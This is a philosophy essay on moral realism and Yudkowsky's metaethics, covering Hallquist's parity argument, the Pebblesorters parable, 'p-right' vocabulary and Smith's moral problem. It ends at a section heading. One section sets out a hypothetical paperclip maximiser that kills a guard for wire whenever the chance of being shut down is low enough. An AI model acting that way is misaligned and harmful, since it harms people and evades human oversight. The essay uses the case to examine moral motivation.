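A mind that never learns can sound modest. It might say that it knows nothing about a coin, so it treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally probable. Yudkowsky, in *Inductive prior*, points out that after thirty heads in a row, this mind still gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads, whereas Laplace's rule gives 31/32. This is the "maximum-entropy" prior, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. The monkey's 1/4 is not quite the same, but any fixed probability prevents learning in the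 same way. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, reluctantly concluded that an account of rationality must permit such priors, however unwelcome the results of adopting them.

All four minds in the table apply the formula correctly, and none contradicts itself. In the comments on *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky compared this kind of consistency to owning five maps of a city that agree with one another but might all be wrong. The comparison is relevant to the 2013 objector's proposal that an argument is universally compelling if no mind can reject its conclusion without contradicting itself. Hardly anything in physics passes that test, because a mind can reject almost any prediction about the future and remain consistent, so failing it would not show that a moral claim is false.

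### Hallquist's version of the parity argument

Chris Hallquist, a LessWrong contributor, put the argument together in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (November 2013), after starting a thread about why people found Yudkowsky's metaethics hard to understand. He reported that one commenter in the thread mostly agreed that there are no universally compelling arguments, but wished there were. Hallquist asked why the lack of such arguments should threaten the objectivity of morality if it didn't threaten that of mathematics or science. The commenter replied in astonishment, "Of course there are universally compelling arguments in math and science." Hallquist added that someone else had mentioned seeing the lack of such arguments treated as a decisive refutation of moral realism.

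He had always taken *No Universally Compelling Arguments* to cover every subject, but when he reread it, he found that it had few concrete examples. So he added some from Yudkowsky's other posts: minds that reject modus ponens, minds that reason counter-inductively, and minds that never learn. His argument has the following steps.

1. For every argument in mathematics or science, some possible mind is unconvinced.
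2. There are nevertheless objective truths in mathematics and science.
3. So a subject can contain objective truths although none of its arguments convinces every possible mind.
4. So the fact that no moral argument convinces every possible mind does not show that there are no objective moral truths.

The argument is valid, and few people will want to deny the second step. Hallquist illustrated it with young-earth creationists, who believe that the Earth is only thousands of years old. It used to disturb him that no evidence might persuade some of them. He said that whether any actual human is like that is an empirical question, but that such minds are certainly possible, and the thought no longer bothered him. Someone who accepts that a creationist could be unpersuadable, and still thinks that the Earth has a definite age, has no good reason to treat an unpersuadable opponent of morality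 as a disproof of moral truth.

A commenter called Jack suspected that the reasoning was this: nobody has justified induction or modus ponens, yet they seem objective and true; my moral beliefs have no justification either; therefore they are objective and true. That would be a terrible argument, and would work equally well for astrology. Another commenter, pragmatist, replied that the argument only answers a common objection to moral realism and does not try to prove realism. Jack complained that any "free-floating belief" could be defended in this way. A third commenter answered him well by saying that refuting an argument against something is different from defending it. Astrology should be rejected because its predictions fail, not because some minds cannot be persuaded of it.

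One commenter in the same discussion raised a better objection. They granted that universal persuasion is a poor test of objectivity, but thought that people use the phrase to express a different worry, that nobody knows how evidence should change a moral belief. Pragmatist gave the example of someone who is about to use a barrel for target practice and learns that a child is hiding in it. That person should become much more confident that shooting at the barrel is wrong. A sceptic will say that this takes for granted that harming children is wrong. Pragmatist agreed, but pointed out that learning about facts takes prior beliefs for granted too, since a mind with a maximum-entropy prior never learns anything.

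This reply is partly right, because both kinds of learning need a starting point that the evidence does not provide. But a bad starting point about coloured balls leads to errors that others can see, even if the mind making them may never learn from them. If 80% of the balls in a very large barrel are red, a mind that follows Laplace's rule will soon guess red and be right about 80% of the time. The mind fixed on 1/4 will keep guessing white and be right about 20% of the time. It is much less obvious what observable errors a mind with the wrong moral assumptions would make. Mathematics offers the moral realist some support, because mathematicians do not test their theorems by prediction either. But mathematicians have proofs, and they agree remarkably well about which ones are correct.

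### Any mind at all, or any sane mind

The most important reply in the comments on Hallquist's post was that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. In the first sense, an argument must convince anything at all, including a rock or a mind that reasons counter-inductively, and the commenter thought it well established that no argument in any subject does this. In the second, it must convince any sufficiently sane or intelligent mind. The commenter expected all such minds to accept relativity and quantum mechanics eventually, at least as approximations, but did not expect any argument to persuade a sane paperclip maximiser to value life, beauty and justice. The commenter said that Hallquist was using the first sense and the people who were bothered were using the second.

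Another critic made the same point more bluntly. People who believe in universally compelling arguments in science do not need anybody to tell them that the arguments would fail on crazy people or pocket calculators, because they never counted those as part of the universe in question. The two senses correspond to premises (a), about any mind at all, and (b), about competent reasoners. Hallquist's examples are all aimed at (a). The Tortoise will not draw a simple conclusion, the counter-inductive mind is wrong about nearly everything it predicts, and the mind that never learns might as well keep its eyes shut. His unpersuadable creationist is closer to a counterexample to (b), since this mind may get along perfectly well in the rest of life. But it is unreliable about the age of the Earth, so a defender of (b) can point to the evidence that it ignores or misjudges. The defender will want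 to know what the corresponding error is when a capable mind rejects a moral argument. (Hallquist himself added, after the first comments came in, that some readers might really be troubled by the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently.)

### Does "sane" just mean "agrees with us"?

Another commenter, Said Achmiz, thought the appeal to sane minds was a dodge. If "sane" means having whatever properties make a mind accept our favourite arguments, then all sane minds accept them by definition. One could defend any claim this way. For example, one could say that somebody who does not find ice cream delicious lacks a property needed to appreciate it, and so hardly counts as a mind.

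Tyrrell McAllister answered with a definition of sanity that does not mention agreement. A mind is sane to the extent that it tends to draw true conclusions from widely varied bodies of evidence. We expect a sane mind to use modus ponens because we believe it leads from truths to truths, but the definition does not require it. McAllister added that in a world where modus ponens led people astray, if such a thing makes sense, a sane mind would not use it.

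McAllister's definition passes a simple test because it could count against us. Suppose a visitor in 1850 denied that two clocks in relative motion keep the same time. Every physicist on Earth would have disagreed, but the visitor would have been right. McAllister's definition would have classified the visitor as the better reasoner about time, while a definition based on agreement with us would have classified the visitor as insane.

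However, a method's reliability depends on where somebody uses it. If Yudkowsky's monkey really did fill the barrel, the mind fixed on 1/4 is right from the first draw, while the follower of Laplace's rule has to learn the proportion from the draws. Neth cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem from machine learning theory, according to which all learning methods have the same expected accuracy if every possible sequence of events is equally probable. A "wide variety" of evidence therefore has to mean something like the variety the actual world provides, because if every conceivable sequence had equal weight, nobody would be saner than anybody else. One commenter on Hallquist's post remarked that counter-inductive minds would do well in counter-inductive worlds, but doubted that the idea of such a world makes sense in the long run.

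This makes sanity depend on what the world is like, not on what we think. We still have to use our own methods to judge which methods are reliable, and the counter-inductive mind will not accept our conclusion. LessWrong's page *Priors* describes two political leaders with a milder version of this problem. Neither can show that his beliefs are better than the other's unless he can show that they came from sources that track reality better. That may be hard to show, and the other leader may refuse to listen, but neither difficulty changes how reliable the sources are.

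Other commenters tried to define the relevant minds by how successfully they act. One suggested counting anything effective enough to threaten the commenter's own values. That includes the paperclip maximiser, but it also includes the flu virus, which, as someone pointed out, can't be taught mathematics. A commenter called dspeyer made a better suggestion, which was to consider only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. This excludes a mind that doesn't want to die, believes that drinking the poison will kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison, because such a mind would soon be dead. For the minds that remain, dspeyer thought there are universally compelling arguments in mathematics and perhaps elsewhere, but did not see how to get anything interesting about morality this way.

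Kaj Sotala objected that a mind can also do well by refusing to be persuaded, as people do when their jobs or friendships depend on not understanding something. Another reader doubted that a mind could ignore modus ponens and still function, and somebody suggested that it might ignore the rule only on some occasions, as the Tortoise does. Practical success therefore selects much more strongly for good reasoning about poison than for good reasoning about everything. McAllister's definition is still better because it directly requires true conclusions.

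However, a commenter immediately found a loophole in it. If there are moral truths and the paperclip maximiser fails to draw true conclusions about them, it seems to count as insufficiently sane. That would make (b) true by definition, and Achmiz's charge would be correct after all. To avoid this, we have to judge a mind's competence by how well it does with physics, arithmetic, barrels and the like, not by its moral conclusions. It is then an open question whether a mind that passes would also accept true moral claims.

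### Agreement about facts and agreement about goals

The critics had a partial answer to this. They thought that competent minds would end up agreeing about physics but might never agree about values. The barrel example shows why agreement about physics is plausible. Suppose 80% of the balls in a very large barrel are red. One mind follows Laplace's rule, and another starts out strongly inclined to expect an even split, as though it had already seen 50 red balls and 50 white ones. After ten draws, eight of them red, they give the next ball a 75% and a 53% chance of being red. After 1,000 draws, 800 of them red, the figures are 80% and 77%. After 10,000 draws, with the same share of reds, they differ by about 0.3 percentage points. The two minds could start from different opinions and still come to agree because neither had ruled out the truth, as the mind fixed on 1/4 had done.

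Nothing comparable seems to happen to goals. As one commenter put it, a goal is not an empirical proposition. A mind that wants red balls and a mind that wants white ones can agree on exactly what the barrel contains, and no number of draws will give them a reason to want the same colour.

A commenter questioned how deep this contrast goes. Someone had cited a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that two people with the same prior cannot assign different probabilities to a claim if each knows the other's current probability, both know that they both know it, and so on. There is no similar theorem about goals. But Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, and the commenter asked why we should expect all rational minds to share a prior while allowing each its own goals. If we assume that minds share a prior but differ in their goals, it is not surprising that they agree about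 physics but not about values.

The calculation with the two open-minded observers partly answers this doubt, since their views moved closer together without a common prior. But this happened only because we had already excluded minds that give the truth no chance. A moral realist might ask for a similar exclusion in ethics, such as of minds that are closed to moral considerations from the outset. The realist would then need to define "closed" in terms that do not simply mean having the wrong morality. In the barrel example, we can define it exactly, as giving a probability of zero to every mixture except one.

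The contrast is also about goals, while (b) is about beliefs. Two minds that want different things may still agree about what is right. The parity argument rules out (a), so nobody who believes in moral truth needs an argument that the Tortoise will accept. Someone who holds (b) can still ask whether a mind that is reliable about everything else might hear the whole case against slavery and disbelieve the conclusion. Someone who holds (c), that a moral truth must move any competent reasoner to act, can ask whether such a mind might believe the conclusion and keep slaves anyway.

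## The Pebblesorters: correct answers that outsiders do not care about

The Tortoise and the counter-inductive mind reject good moral arguments because they reject good arguments of every kind. In the parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (August 2008), Yudkowsky also described a species, the Pebblesorters, that reasons well but takes no interest in human morality. The Pebblesorters have philosophers, computers and nuclear weapons, and they care only about making heaps with the correct number of pebbles. Readers have to work out that the correct numbers are the primes.

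A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Eight pebbles can form a rectangle with two rows of four, but a prime number of pebbles, such as seven, can only form a single line.

### Mistakes and proofs about heaps

The Pebblesorters all agree that the most important thing is to make correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. Their philosophers hold that the only justified reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort pebbles. But none of them can say what makes a heap correct. They rely on intuition, which gets less trustworthy as the heaps get bigger.

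In early times the Pebblesorters mostly built small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago the Great Leader Biko made a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his followers made many more. 91 is 7 × 13, but it is easy to mistake for a prime because it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Over the next few centuries the best-educated Pebblesorters came to feel that these heaps were incorrect, and eventually they scattered them all, including Biko's original, which contained 91 different precious stones.

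Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher from the country that favoured such heaps put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19, and that country reluctantly stopped building heaps of 1957. Since 1957 = 19 × 103, the pebbles in such a heap would fill 19 rows of 103. Someone searching for the factors of 1957 has to rule out 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 before reaching 19, but anyone shown 19 and 103 can check the answer with one multiplication.

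There are truths about which heaps are correct, and a whole civilisation can be wrong about them. Neither Biko's authority nor his followers' agreement made a heap of 91 correct. Later generations corrected an error when they scattered his heaps, because 91 was always divisible by 7. Pebblesorters can also prove things to one another, although they find the proofs convincing without knowing what a prime is.

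One commenter found it hard to believe that a species with computers had never worked out the pattern. Another replied that if the pattern had been too complicated, readers would not have noticed it either. A third, ShardPhoenix, thought the analogy strained because the basis of human morality is presumably far more complicated than "prime numbers = good". This objection is fair, because the parable shows only that people can apply a standard, correct their mistakes about it and argue about it without being able to state it. It does not show whether human moral judgments follow any single standard.

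### The Heap Relativists

Some Pebblesorting philosophers, the Heap Relativists, deny that any of this is progress. They think opinions about heaps have drifted at random, and that each age seems wiser than the last only because people condemn past views that differ from their own. They cite the continuing disagreement about large heaps as proof that nothing really makes 91 incorrect. If someone objects, "13!", they reply that treating 13 as a counterargument is only another convention.

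Their argument from disagreement fails because people can disagree about hard cases even when easier ones are settled. Large numbers take longer to factorise than small ones, so we should expect Pebblesorters to disagree about large heaps even if every heap is either correct or incorrect. The reply about 13 resembles the Tortoise's refusal to draw a conclusion. A philosopher can always decline to see why 13 matters, but 91 pebbles form seven rows of 13 whether or not anyone thinks that matters.

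The Heap Relativists would have a stronger case if they said that only Pebblesorters care about correct heaps. A human visitor could check the multiplication, agree that 1957 is not prime, and see no reason to scatter the heap. The proof that ended the war motivates only listeners who already want their heaps to be correct, and nothing in the parable would give anyone else that desire. But the Pebblesorters' question can still have an answer, just as a crossword clue has an answer even though most people have no interest in crosswords.

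In the parable, the Pebblesorters may soon create artificial intelligence, and the Heap Relativists warn that a machine might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. They think it would be "no righter or wronger" than the Pebblesorters, but they would still want bombs strapped to the computers to force it to build heaps of 7. Most Pebblesorters think this is absurd, because a superintelligence would see at a glance that 8 is incorrect. They think that even a machine Biko had built to maximise heaps of 91 would have grown clever enough to see the mistake and changed its goal to heaps of 101 or 103. After all, the Pebblesorters' nearest evolutionary cousins make heaps of only 2 or 3, and occasionally a stupid heap of 9, while fish make no heaps at all.

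The majority is right that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and the Heap Relativists are right to fear that a very intelligent machine might build one anyway. Both seem to go wrong by relying on version (c) of the linking premise, applied to pebbles: if a heap is really incorrect, any sufficiently intelligent mind will refuse to build it. The majority needs this premise to infer that the machine will refuse to build a heap of 8 because 8 is incorrect, and the Heap Relativists need it to infer that 8 is not really incorrect because the machine might build it.

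A commenter objected that a superintelligence would easily work out that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, so if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make heaps of 8. That is plausible, but it assumes they gave the machine the right goal. Biko's machine could calculate that 91 = 7 × 13 and still make heaps of 91, because its goal does not involve primes.

Other readers thought the parable supported relativism about human morality. One wrote that "of course there's no right way to sort pebbles". Most people would agree, because the size of a heap makes no moral difference, but the Pebblesorters were not asking a moral question.

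### Right and p-right

On 14 August, four days after the parable, Yudkowsky introduced a vocabulary that separates the two questions. He began with a dispute about fairness in which five people find a pie in the woods and one of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. Yudkowsky thought that Dennis's fair share is a fifth, however long he holds out. He argued that "fair" cannot just mean "what everyone can be convinced is fair", because that definition doesn't specify what people are being convinced of. Defining the made-up word "xyblz" as "whatever everyone can be convinced is xyblz" fails for the same reason, since nobody can be convinced that something is xyblz until the word has a meaning.

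This is a good argument against one defense of the linking premise. If being right consisted in being able to convince everyone, nothing would be right unless it could persuade every mind, but "right" would then have the same defect as "xyblz". Persuasion might still be a *test* of what is right, as it might be of what is fair, but the defender would need a reason to think the test is reliable.

Yudkowsky then put a "p" in front of the Pebblesorters' words. A Pebblesorter p-should scatter a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, because 38 = 2 × 19 and 19 is prime. Doing so is p-right, but it is neither right nor wrong in the human sense, and spending one's life on it would be pointless. Music is p-pointless, since it sorts no pebbles. Yudkowsky thought humans and Pebblesorters could agree on all of this, because they are asking different questions.

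The same goes for "arbitrary", which Yudkowsky used for something that should have a justification but doesn't. By that standard, a life spent sorting pebbles is arbitrary and kindness isn't. Kindness is p-arbitrary, but this didn't worry him, because "P-arbitrariness is arbitrary". He said humanity really is better than the Pebblesorters because it cares about sentient lives, just as they are p-better because they care about heaps. When asked which perspective he chose, he said the human one, "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". He therefore said he was not a moral relativist, "not even in the slightest".

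He added that he would expect any logically omniscient reasoner to agree that human morality is not arbitrary. A logically omniscient reasoner knows every truth of logic and mathematics, including everything that follows from its own beliefs. This expectation is consistent with his June claim because it covers only some possible minds. A mind built to reject every argument is not logically omniscient, so its disagreement would not be a counterexample.

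One reader asked which kind of arbitrariness the omniscient reasoner would be ruling out, the human kind or its own. It must be the human kind. An omniscient Pebblesorter who has learned what English speakers mean by "arbitrary" would agree that human morality is not arbitrary, point out that it is p-arbitrary, and go back to its pebbles. It agrees with a belief and does not acquire a motive. (It would also need to know some ordinary facts, because logic alone cannot tell anyone what an English word means.)

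Understood this way, the claim is much easier to defend than it sounds, but it also establishes less. An omniscient human would have to agree that sorting pebbles is not p-arbitrary, so each standard passes when judged by its own criteria. The counter-inductive mind also approved of its own method, but we could show outsiders that its predictions keep failing. A well-informed Pebblesorter makes no such errors, so nobody can discredit its way of life by pointing to a false prediction.

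### A model in which both claims hold

The clearest way to show that Yudkowsky's two claims are consistent is to describe a small imaginary world, or what logicians call a model, where both are true. One model is enough to prove this, because contradictory claims can't both be true in any model.

In this world there are two acts, rescuing a drowning child and splitting a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19. The word "right" applies only to the rescue and "p-right" only to the split, no matter who uses the words or what anyone thinks. There are also three minds. The human and the Pebblesorter accept every sound argument, meaning one with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and accept no others. The third, the refuser, rejects every argument. Suppose too that each true statement in the table has at least one sound argument for it.

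| Mind | Accepts that the rescue is right? | Accepts that the split is p-right? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | yes | yes | rescues the child |
| Pebblesorter | yes | yes | splits the heap |
| Refuser | no | no | nothing |

No argument persuades every mind, because the refuser rejects any argument we choose.

The claim about truth holds because "the rescue is right" is true, and not just relative to someone. We did not use the table to establish this, and the rescue would still be right if we removed the human from the model or added a million more refusers.

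Yudkowsky's claim about omniscient reasoners also holds in the model if the human and the Pebblesorter know every logical truth. They have the same beliefs about both acts but do different things.

The two claims contradict each other if we add version (a) of the linking premise, which is about any mind at all. Since it is true that the rescue is right, version (a) implies that some argument for it convinces every mind, but according to the claim about persuasion, there is no such argument. Changing the details of the model would not remove this contradiction. Version (b), about competent reasoners, causes no contradiction, because both competent reasoners in the model accept that the rescue is right. Version (c) fails in the model, because the Pebblesorter is a competent reasoner and this truth does not move it to act.

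Larry D'Anna, a reader of the series, asked whether everyone who disbelieves in universally compelling arguments is a relativist. Another reader answered, "Yeah, pretty much," reasoning that without such arguments no moral code compels everyone, so whichever code compels you does so relative to who you are, which makes morality relative. This inference fails in the model, where the standard that *moves* a mind depends on the mind, as the last column shows, but what is right is the same in every row. The reader had described moral absolutists as believing in rules that are "rightly binding and compelling" for everyone. That phrase combines being bound by a rule with being moved by it, but a rule might apply to the Pebblesorter without having any effect on it.

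### Is "right" like "prime" or like "tall"?

The proof of consistency has a cost. It stipulates that "right" stands for one fixed property, and a relativist denies exactly that.

A relativist could build a second model with the same acts and the same minds behaving in the same way, but with only one moral word. In this model nothing is simply right. The rescue is right for humans, and the split is right for Pebblesorters. The refuser still rejects every argument, so it is still true that no argument persuades every mind. We therefore cannot use this fact to decide which model describes how people actually use moral words.

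Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, explains the second view by comparing "wrong" with "tall". A man might count as tall among the Mbuti but not among the Kikuyu, and there is no further question about whether he is simply tall. Similarly, a relativist thinks that "wrong" is incomplete until we say which community's members it is wrong for. By this definition, Yudkowsky was not a relativist, because he treated "right" as already complete, like "prime". In the comments, he told Roko, the reader who had argued with him in June, that it was odd to call *him* the relativist when he was treating rightness as a constant and Roko was treating it as a variable.

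Roko complained that this vocabulary makes relativism impossible, because any moral theory picks out some fixed property that each act either has or lacks. A reader called Yvain put the same complaint better, using Einstein's theory of relativity. Suppose five years have passed on Earth since a spaceship left, but only one year on board. Physicists say each figure is correct in its own frame of reference. But we could define "year" as a year measured on Earth. The travellers would then be wrong to say that one year had passed, since they would really mean one "s-year", and we could announce that time is not relative. Yvain thought nobody could be a relativist about anything by Yudkowsky's standards.

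This is a serious objection. We could do the same with Velleman's example by deciding that "tall" means "over 180 centimetres". Whether someone is tall would then be objective, with no need to ask "tall for whom?", but only because we had changed what the word means. Yudkowsky's denial of relativism therefore depends on whether he is right about what people *already* mean by "good". He seems to have realised this, because he insisted that he was not redefining the word and meant the same by it as everyone else.

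Ordinary speech gives him some support. People who call a jockey tall will readily add "for a jockey", but people who call slavery wrong don't usually add "for us", and many would feel that adding it took back what they had said. A relativist can reply that speakers don't notice the missing phrase because everyone around them would fill it in the same way. People talked about time for thousands of years without mentioning frames of reference, and that didn't show that there were none. So ordinary speech doesn't settle the question, and readers took it up again in 2010 using a different alien species.

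A commenter called Nominull defended Yudkowsky against the charge of moral relativism. Nominull argued that calling him a moral relativist because he realises that a Pebblesorter might care about primes instead of morality is like calling him a relativist about *primes* because he realises that a human might care about morality instead. Yudkowsky thanked Nominull and was glad that someone understood. The comparison shows that differences in what minds care about are not enough to establish relativism, but it doesn't show that "right" is fixed in the way that "prime" is, which Yvain had questioned.

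### Swapping the two vocabularies

Roko had another worry, which does not depend on the meaning of "relativism". He noticed that Yudkowsky's post reads the same if we swap his notions with the Pebblesorters'. Yudkowsky says that humans are better and Pebblesorters merely p-better, but a Pebblesorter can say that its own species is p-better and humans merely better. When Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that it "so happens" that humans do good and Pebblesorters do not, a later reader repeated the sentence with the species swapped and a "p" in front of "good".

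If we swap "right" with "p-right", the human with the Pebblesorter, and the rescue with the split, every true statement about the model remains true. So nothing in the model's structure marks out "right" as the standard that matters, or suggests that the universe itself favours human morality.

But this symmetry does not make either standard relative. If one traveller wants to go to Paris and another wants to go to Rome, a description of their situation might read the same after we swapped the travellers and the cities. Whether a particular train goes to Paris would still not depend on what anyone wants. The symmetry shows only that nothing about the railway makes Paris the right destination. Similarly, the symmetry between the two standards does not affect whether moral claims are true, but it counts against the idea that moral truth has authority over every mind. Yudkowsky accepted this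 limit and described his theory in a comment as "real and objective, just not universal".

Roko also thought that calling humans better than Pebblesorters was empty praise, because Yudkowsky had defined "good" as whatever humans do. This charge is mistaken, because Yudkowsky answered that "good" stands for things like sentient beings living, people being happy, and individuals controlling their own lives. On that definition, a massacre is not good even if humans carry it out. But a better version of the charge survives, which is that the list contains things humans care about because humans drew it up. Yudkowsky replied that the existence of creatures built to do right may be a "moral miracle" but is not a "causal miracle", since evolution produced creatures that care about one another, and those creatures came to have a word for what they care about. A Pebblesorter could explain its own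 good fortune in the same way, so the reply answers the charge of emptiness but does not remove the symmetry between humans and Pebblesorters.

Roko believed that some values are exceptions to the symmetry between humans and Pebblesorters. He defined these universal instrumental values as whatever one must pursue first to achieve any other goal. Energy might be an example, since both species need it. Another reader replied that the proposed examples help with some goals only under some conditions, and can be useless or harmful for others. Yudkowsky thought it a "nonstarter" to value something for its own sake because it helps one get everything else. The proposal also seems to lead to the wrong values. Seizing the other species' planet might help either species get what it wants, but hardly anybody would take that as a sign that it was right.

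### Arbitrating between species

A reader called komponisto objected that this leaves morality unable to arbitrate between beings or groups with different interests, such as humans and Pebblesorters, which komponisto thought was the whole point of a morality that is not relativist. Without such arbitration, in komponisto's view, humans are left to pursue their own interests, "the Pebblesorters be damned", and whoever has the bigger guns will win. Komponisto believed that this is our actual situation, but wanted Yudkowsky to be honest about it. Roko similarly argued that if the two civilisations went to war over the galaxy, no mediator could end the war by explaining that the humans were doing what they ought and the Pebblesorters what they p-ought. Roko also thought it strange to describe such bitter enemies as in complete agreement.

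Yudkowsky replied that a conflict does not have to be a disagreement. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and humans often want something else, but he asked what the two disagree about. He pointed out that game theorists already study agents with different goals without assuming that the agents could all persuade one another to adopt the same ones.

Yudkowsky developed this reply in *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree* (August 2008), which answers a comment by Tim Tyler. Tyler had suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree about what should happen to the rabbit, which would prefer to go on grazing while the fox would prefer to eat it. Yudkowsky answered that by this reasoning hot air disagrees with us, because it rises and we fall. A rabbit eats grass without considering any argument for doing so, so its behaviour expresses no opinion about what anyone should do. He said the same of the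 Pebblesorters, who build prime heaps, but not because they think everyone should.

The comparison works for hot air and probably for rabbits, but it fits Pebblesorters poorly. They have philosophers, they talk about the only justified reason to eat, and they once ended a war because of an argument. If they do not disagree with humans about morality, that is because their opinions and arguments are about heaps, which is the point the "p" vocabulary was designed to make.

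Tyler gave a more practical answer in the comments. He granted that agents with different goals need not disagree about any facts, but thought they may well disagree about how to divide resources, and that this can be a moral issue when people die as a result. They might recognise that arguing is pointless because they share no premises, but Tyler expected them to argue anyway, as countries do over borders and oil.

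A dispute over resources does not have to end in war, even if neither side can change the other's goals. Suppose humans and Pebblesorters both want a planet, a war would ruin 40% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning whatever is left. Each can then expect 30% of the planet from a war, which is half of the remaining 60%. An equal division would give each side 50%, so both have a reason to prefer it, and neither has to convince the other about morality.

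This does not fully answer komponisto, because having bigger guns still affects what each side can get by bargaining, even if nobody fires them. If the humans have a 90% chance of winning the same war, they can expect 54% of the planet and the Pebblesorters only 6%. The humans would now do better by fighting than by accepting an equal division, but both sides would do better than fighting if the humans took 90% and the Pebblesorters 10%.

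But komponisto's objection conflates two things an arbitrator does, reaching a verdict and getting the parties to accept it. We can use human morality to reach a verdict about the planet. Yudkowsky wrote that we can apply the standard of goodness to all intelligent beings, and that "they won't apply it to themselves". The verdict need not favour humans. A later reader thought it would be wrong to destroy or reprogram the Pebblesorters, even though it might be p-right for them to reprogram us. But human morality cannot make the Pebblesorters care about the verdict, any more than theirs can make us care about p-rightness.

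If a moral claim must settle disputes among all competent reasoners to be true, the Pebblesorters are a counterexample to moral truth. But that requirement is a form of version (c), and komponisto's remark about the point of morality only gives us a reason to wish it were met. Showing that a verdict is true only if the losing side has a motive to obey it would take a further argument. Dennis's share of the pie is a fifth even if he never accepts it. Similarly, the stronger humans could offer the Pebblesorters half of the planet because that is fair, and the Pebblesorters could accept because it would mean more heaps.

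## The paperclip maximiser that agrees and is not moved

The model that reconciles Yudkowsky's two claims contains a competent reasoner who accepts that a rescue is right but has no inclination to carry it out. Some philosophers would object that such a mind is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges an act right must be at least slightly inclined to do it. A possible counterexample is a machine that wants only paperclips, grants that killing is wrong, and kills whenever killing produces more paperclips. A commenter on Hallquist's 2013 post expected that you could convince a sufficiently rational paperclip maximiser that killing people is evil, in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, but not convince it to stop.

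The machine is a threat to premise (c), because these three statements contradict one another:

- It is objectively true that killing is wrong.
- An objective moral truth would move any competent reasoner to act.
- The maximiser is a competent reasoner, and the wrongness of killing does not move it.

The list does not include Yudkowsky's June claim about persuasion, because the maximiser may find the argument against killing entirely convincing. A reader who gives up moral truth because of this machine is therefore relying on (c) and on a claim about motives, and would have the same problem even if every mind in existence accepted every good argument.

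### What the machine does with a moral belief

Suppose that the machine chooses whichever act has the highest expected number of paperclips:

expected paperclips from an act = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × paperclips in that outcome

A guard stands between the machine and a store of steel wire. If it negotiates with him, it will get enough wire for 900 paperclips. If it kills him, it will make 1,000, unless people find out and shut it down first, in which case it will make none. If the chance of a shutdown is 20%, killing the guard yields 800 paperclips on average, so the machine negotiates. If the chance is 5%, killing him yields 950, so it kills him.

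Knowing that killing is wrong may well affect this calculation. People try harder to stop a machine that does something wrong, so a machine that understands ethics will predict their behaviour better. But the knowledge can only change the probabilities, because wrongness is not part of the quantity that the machine maximises. The machine held back at 20% only because people might stop it, so if the guard turns out to have no friends, it will kill him while still believing that killing is wrong.

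The formula allows the machine to have true beliefs about right and wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the machine's beliefs are moral judgments, and whether the machine is rational if it ignores them.

### Three claims about moral judgment

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher at Princeton, built his best-known work around this disagreement. He set out an early version in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston, and made it the subject of his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Each of three claims seems plausible, but they seem inconsistent when combined:

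- To judge an act right is to believe something about it.
- Anyone who judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it.
- Beliefs do not motivate by themselves. Motivation also takes a desire.

Philosophers usually trace the claim that beliefs motivate only together with desires to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish thinker. Believing that it is raining gets you to pick up an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, the machine's belief that killing is wrong can motivate it only together with a desire, and its only desire is for paperclips. But if moral judgments necessarily motivate, that belief must itself bring some reluctance to kill.

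Someone could try to keep all three claims by supposing that a suitable desire always accompanies a moral belief. They would then have to explain why it must, since a builder could apparently install the belief without the desire. Most philosophers have instead given up or qualified one of the claims.

Ayer compared moral judgments to exclamations and rejected the idea that they are beliefs. On his view, a machine that does not disapprove of killing can utter the sentence "killing is wrong" but cannot sincerely make the judgment. This removes the clash, but it also gives up cognitivism, so it does not help anyone who wants moral claims to be true in the way Yudkowsky did.

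### Knowledge that would make the machine stop

A more ambitious solution is to claim that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. Mackie, in the opening chapter of his 1977 book, found this idea in Plato. In the *Republic*, philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because their education has taught them to know the Form of the Good, and this knowledge ensures that they pursue it, "overruling any contrary inclinations". A paperclip maximiser with the same knowledge would presumably pursue the good too, even when that meant making fewer paperclips.

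Mackie thought that much of European moral philosophy shared the ambition behind this picture, if not the details. Kant held that pure reason alone can lead to action, although he did not claim he could explain how. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, wrote that what ought to be must be an object of knowledge and so "the same for all minds". He also treated the findings of ethics as precepts.

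Mackie argued that objective values would have to make a difference to what people want. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, had asked readers to compare a world that contains objective values with one in which somebody has annihilated them. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and Hare could see no difference between the two. Mackie replied that the worlds differ in how people might *come* to care. If something in the world validated certain concerns, people could acquire those concerns merely by finding something out. In the world without objective values, acquiring a new concern requires a new emotional development.

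By this standard, we could test for objective values by asking whether a discovery alone might make the maximiser care about the guard. If it knows everything about him and still sees only an obstacle to some wire, that counts against Mackie's opponents. But they can question the standard, because a concern might be correct, or well supported, even if the facts that support it can't produce it in a mind that starts with no concern for anybody.

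Mackie's examples suggest two different accounts of what is strange about moral properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* points out. With Plato's Forms, the strange thing is that recognising a property causes motivation. In an example Mackie took from Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century English philosopher, a situation somehow *demands* a particular act. According to the supplement, this is arguably the more charitable reading of what Mackie found incredible. It also makes the maximiser much less of a problem, because a mind can know about a demand and ignore it, as some drivers do with red lights. On Clarke's picture, a realist therefore doesn't need (c), but must explain what gives the demand its authority.

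### Brink's amoralist

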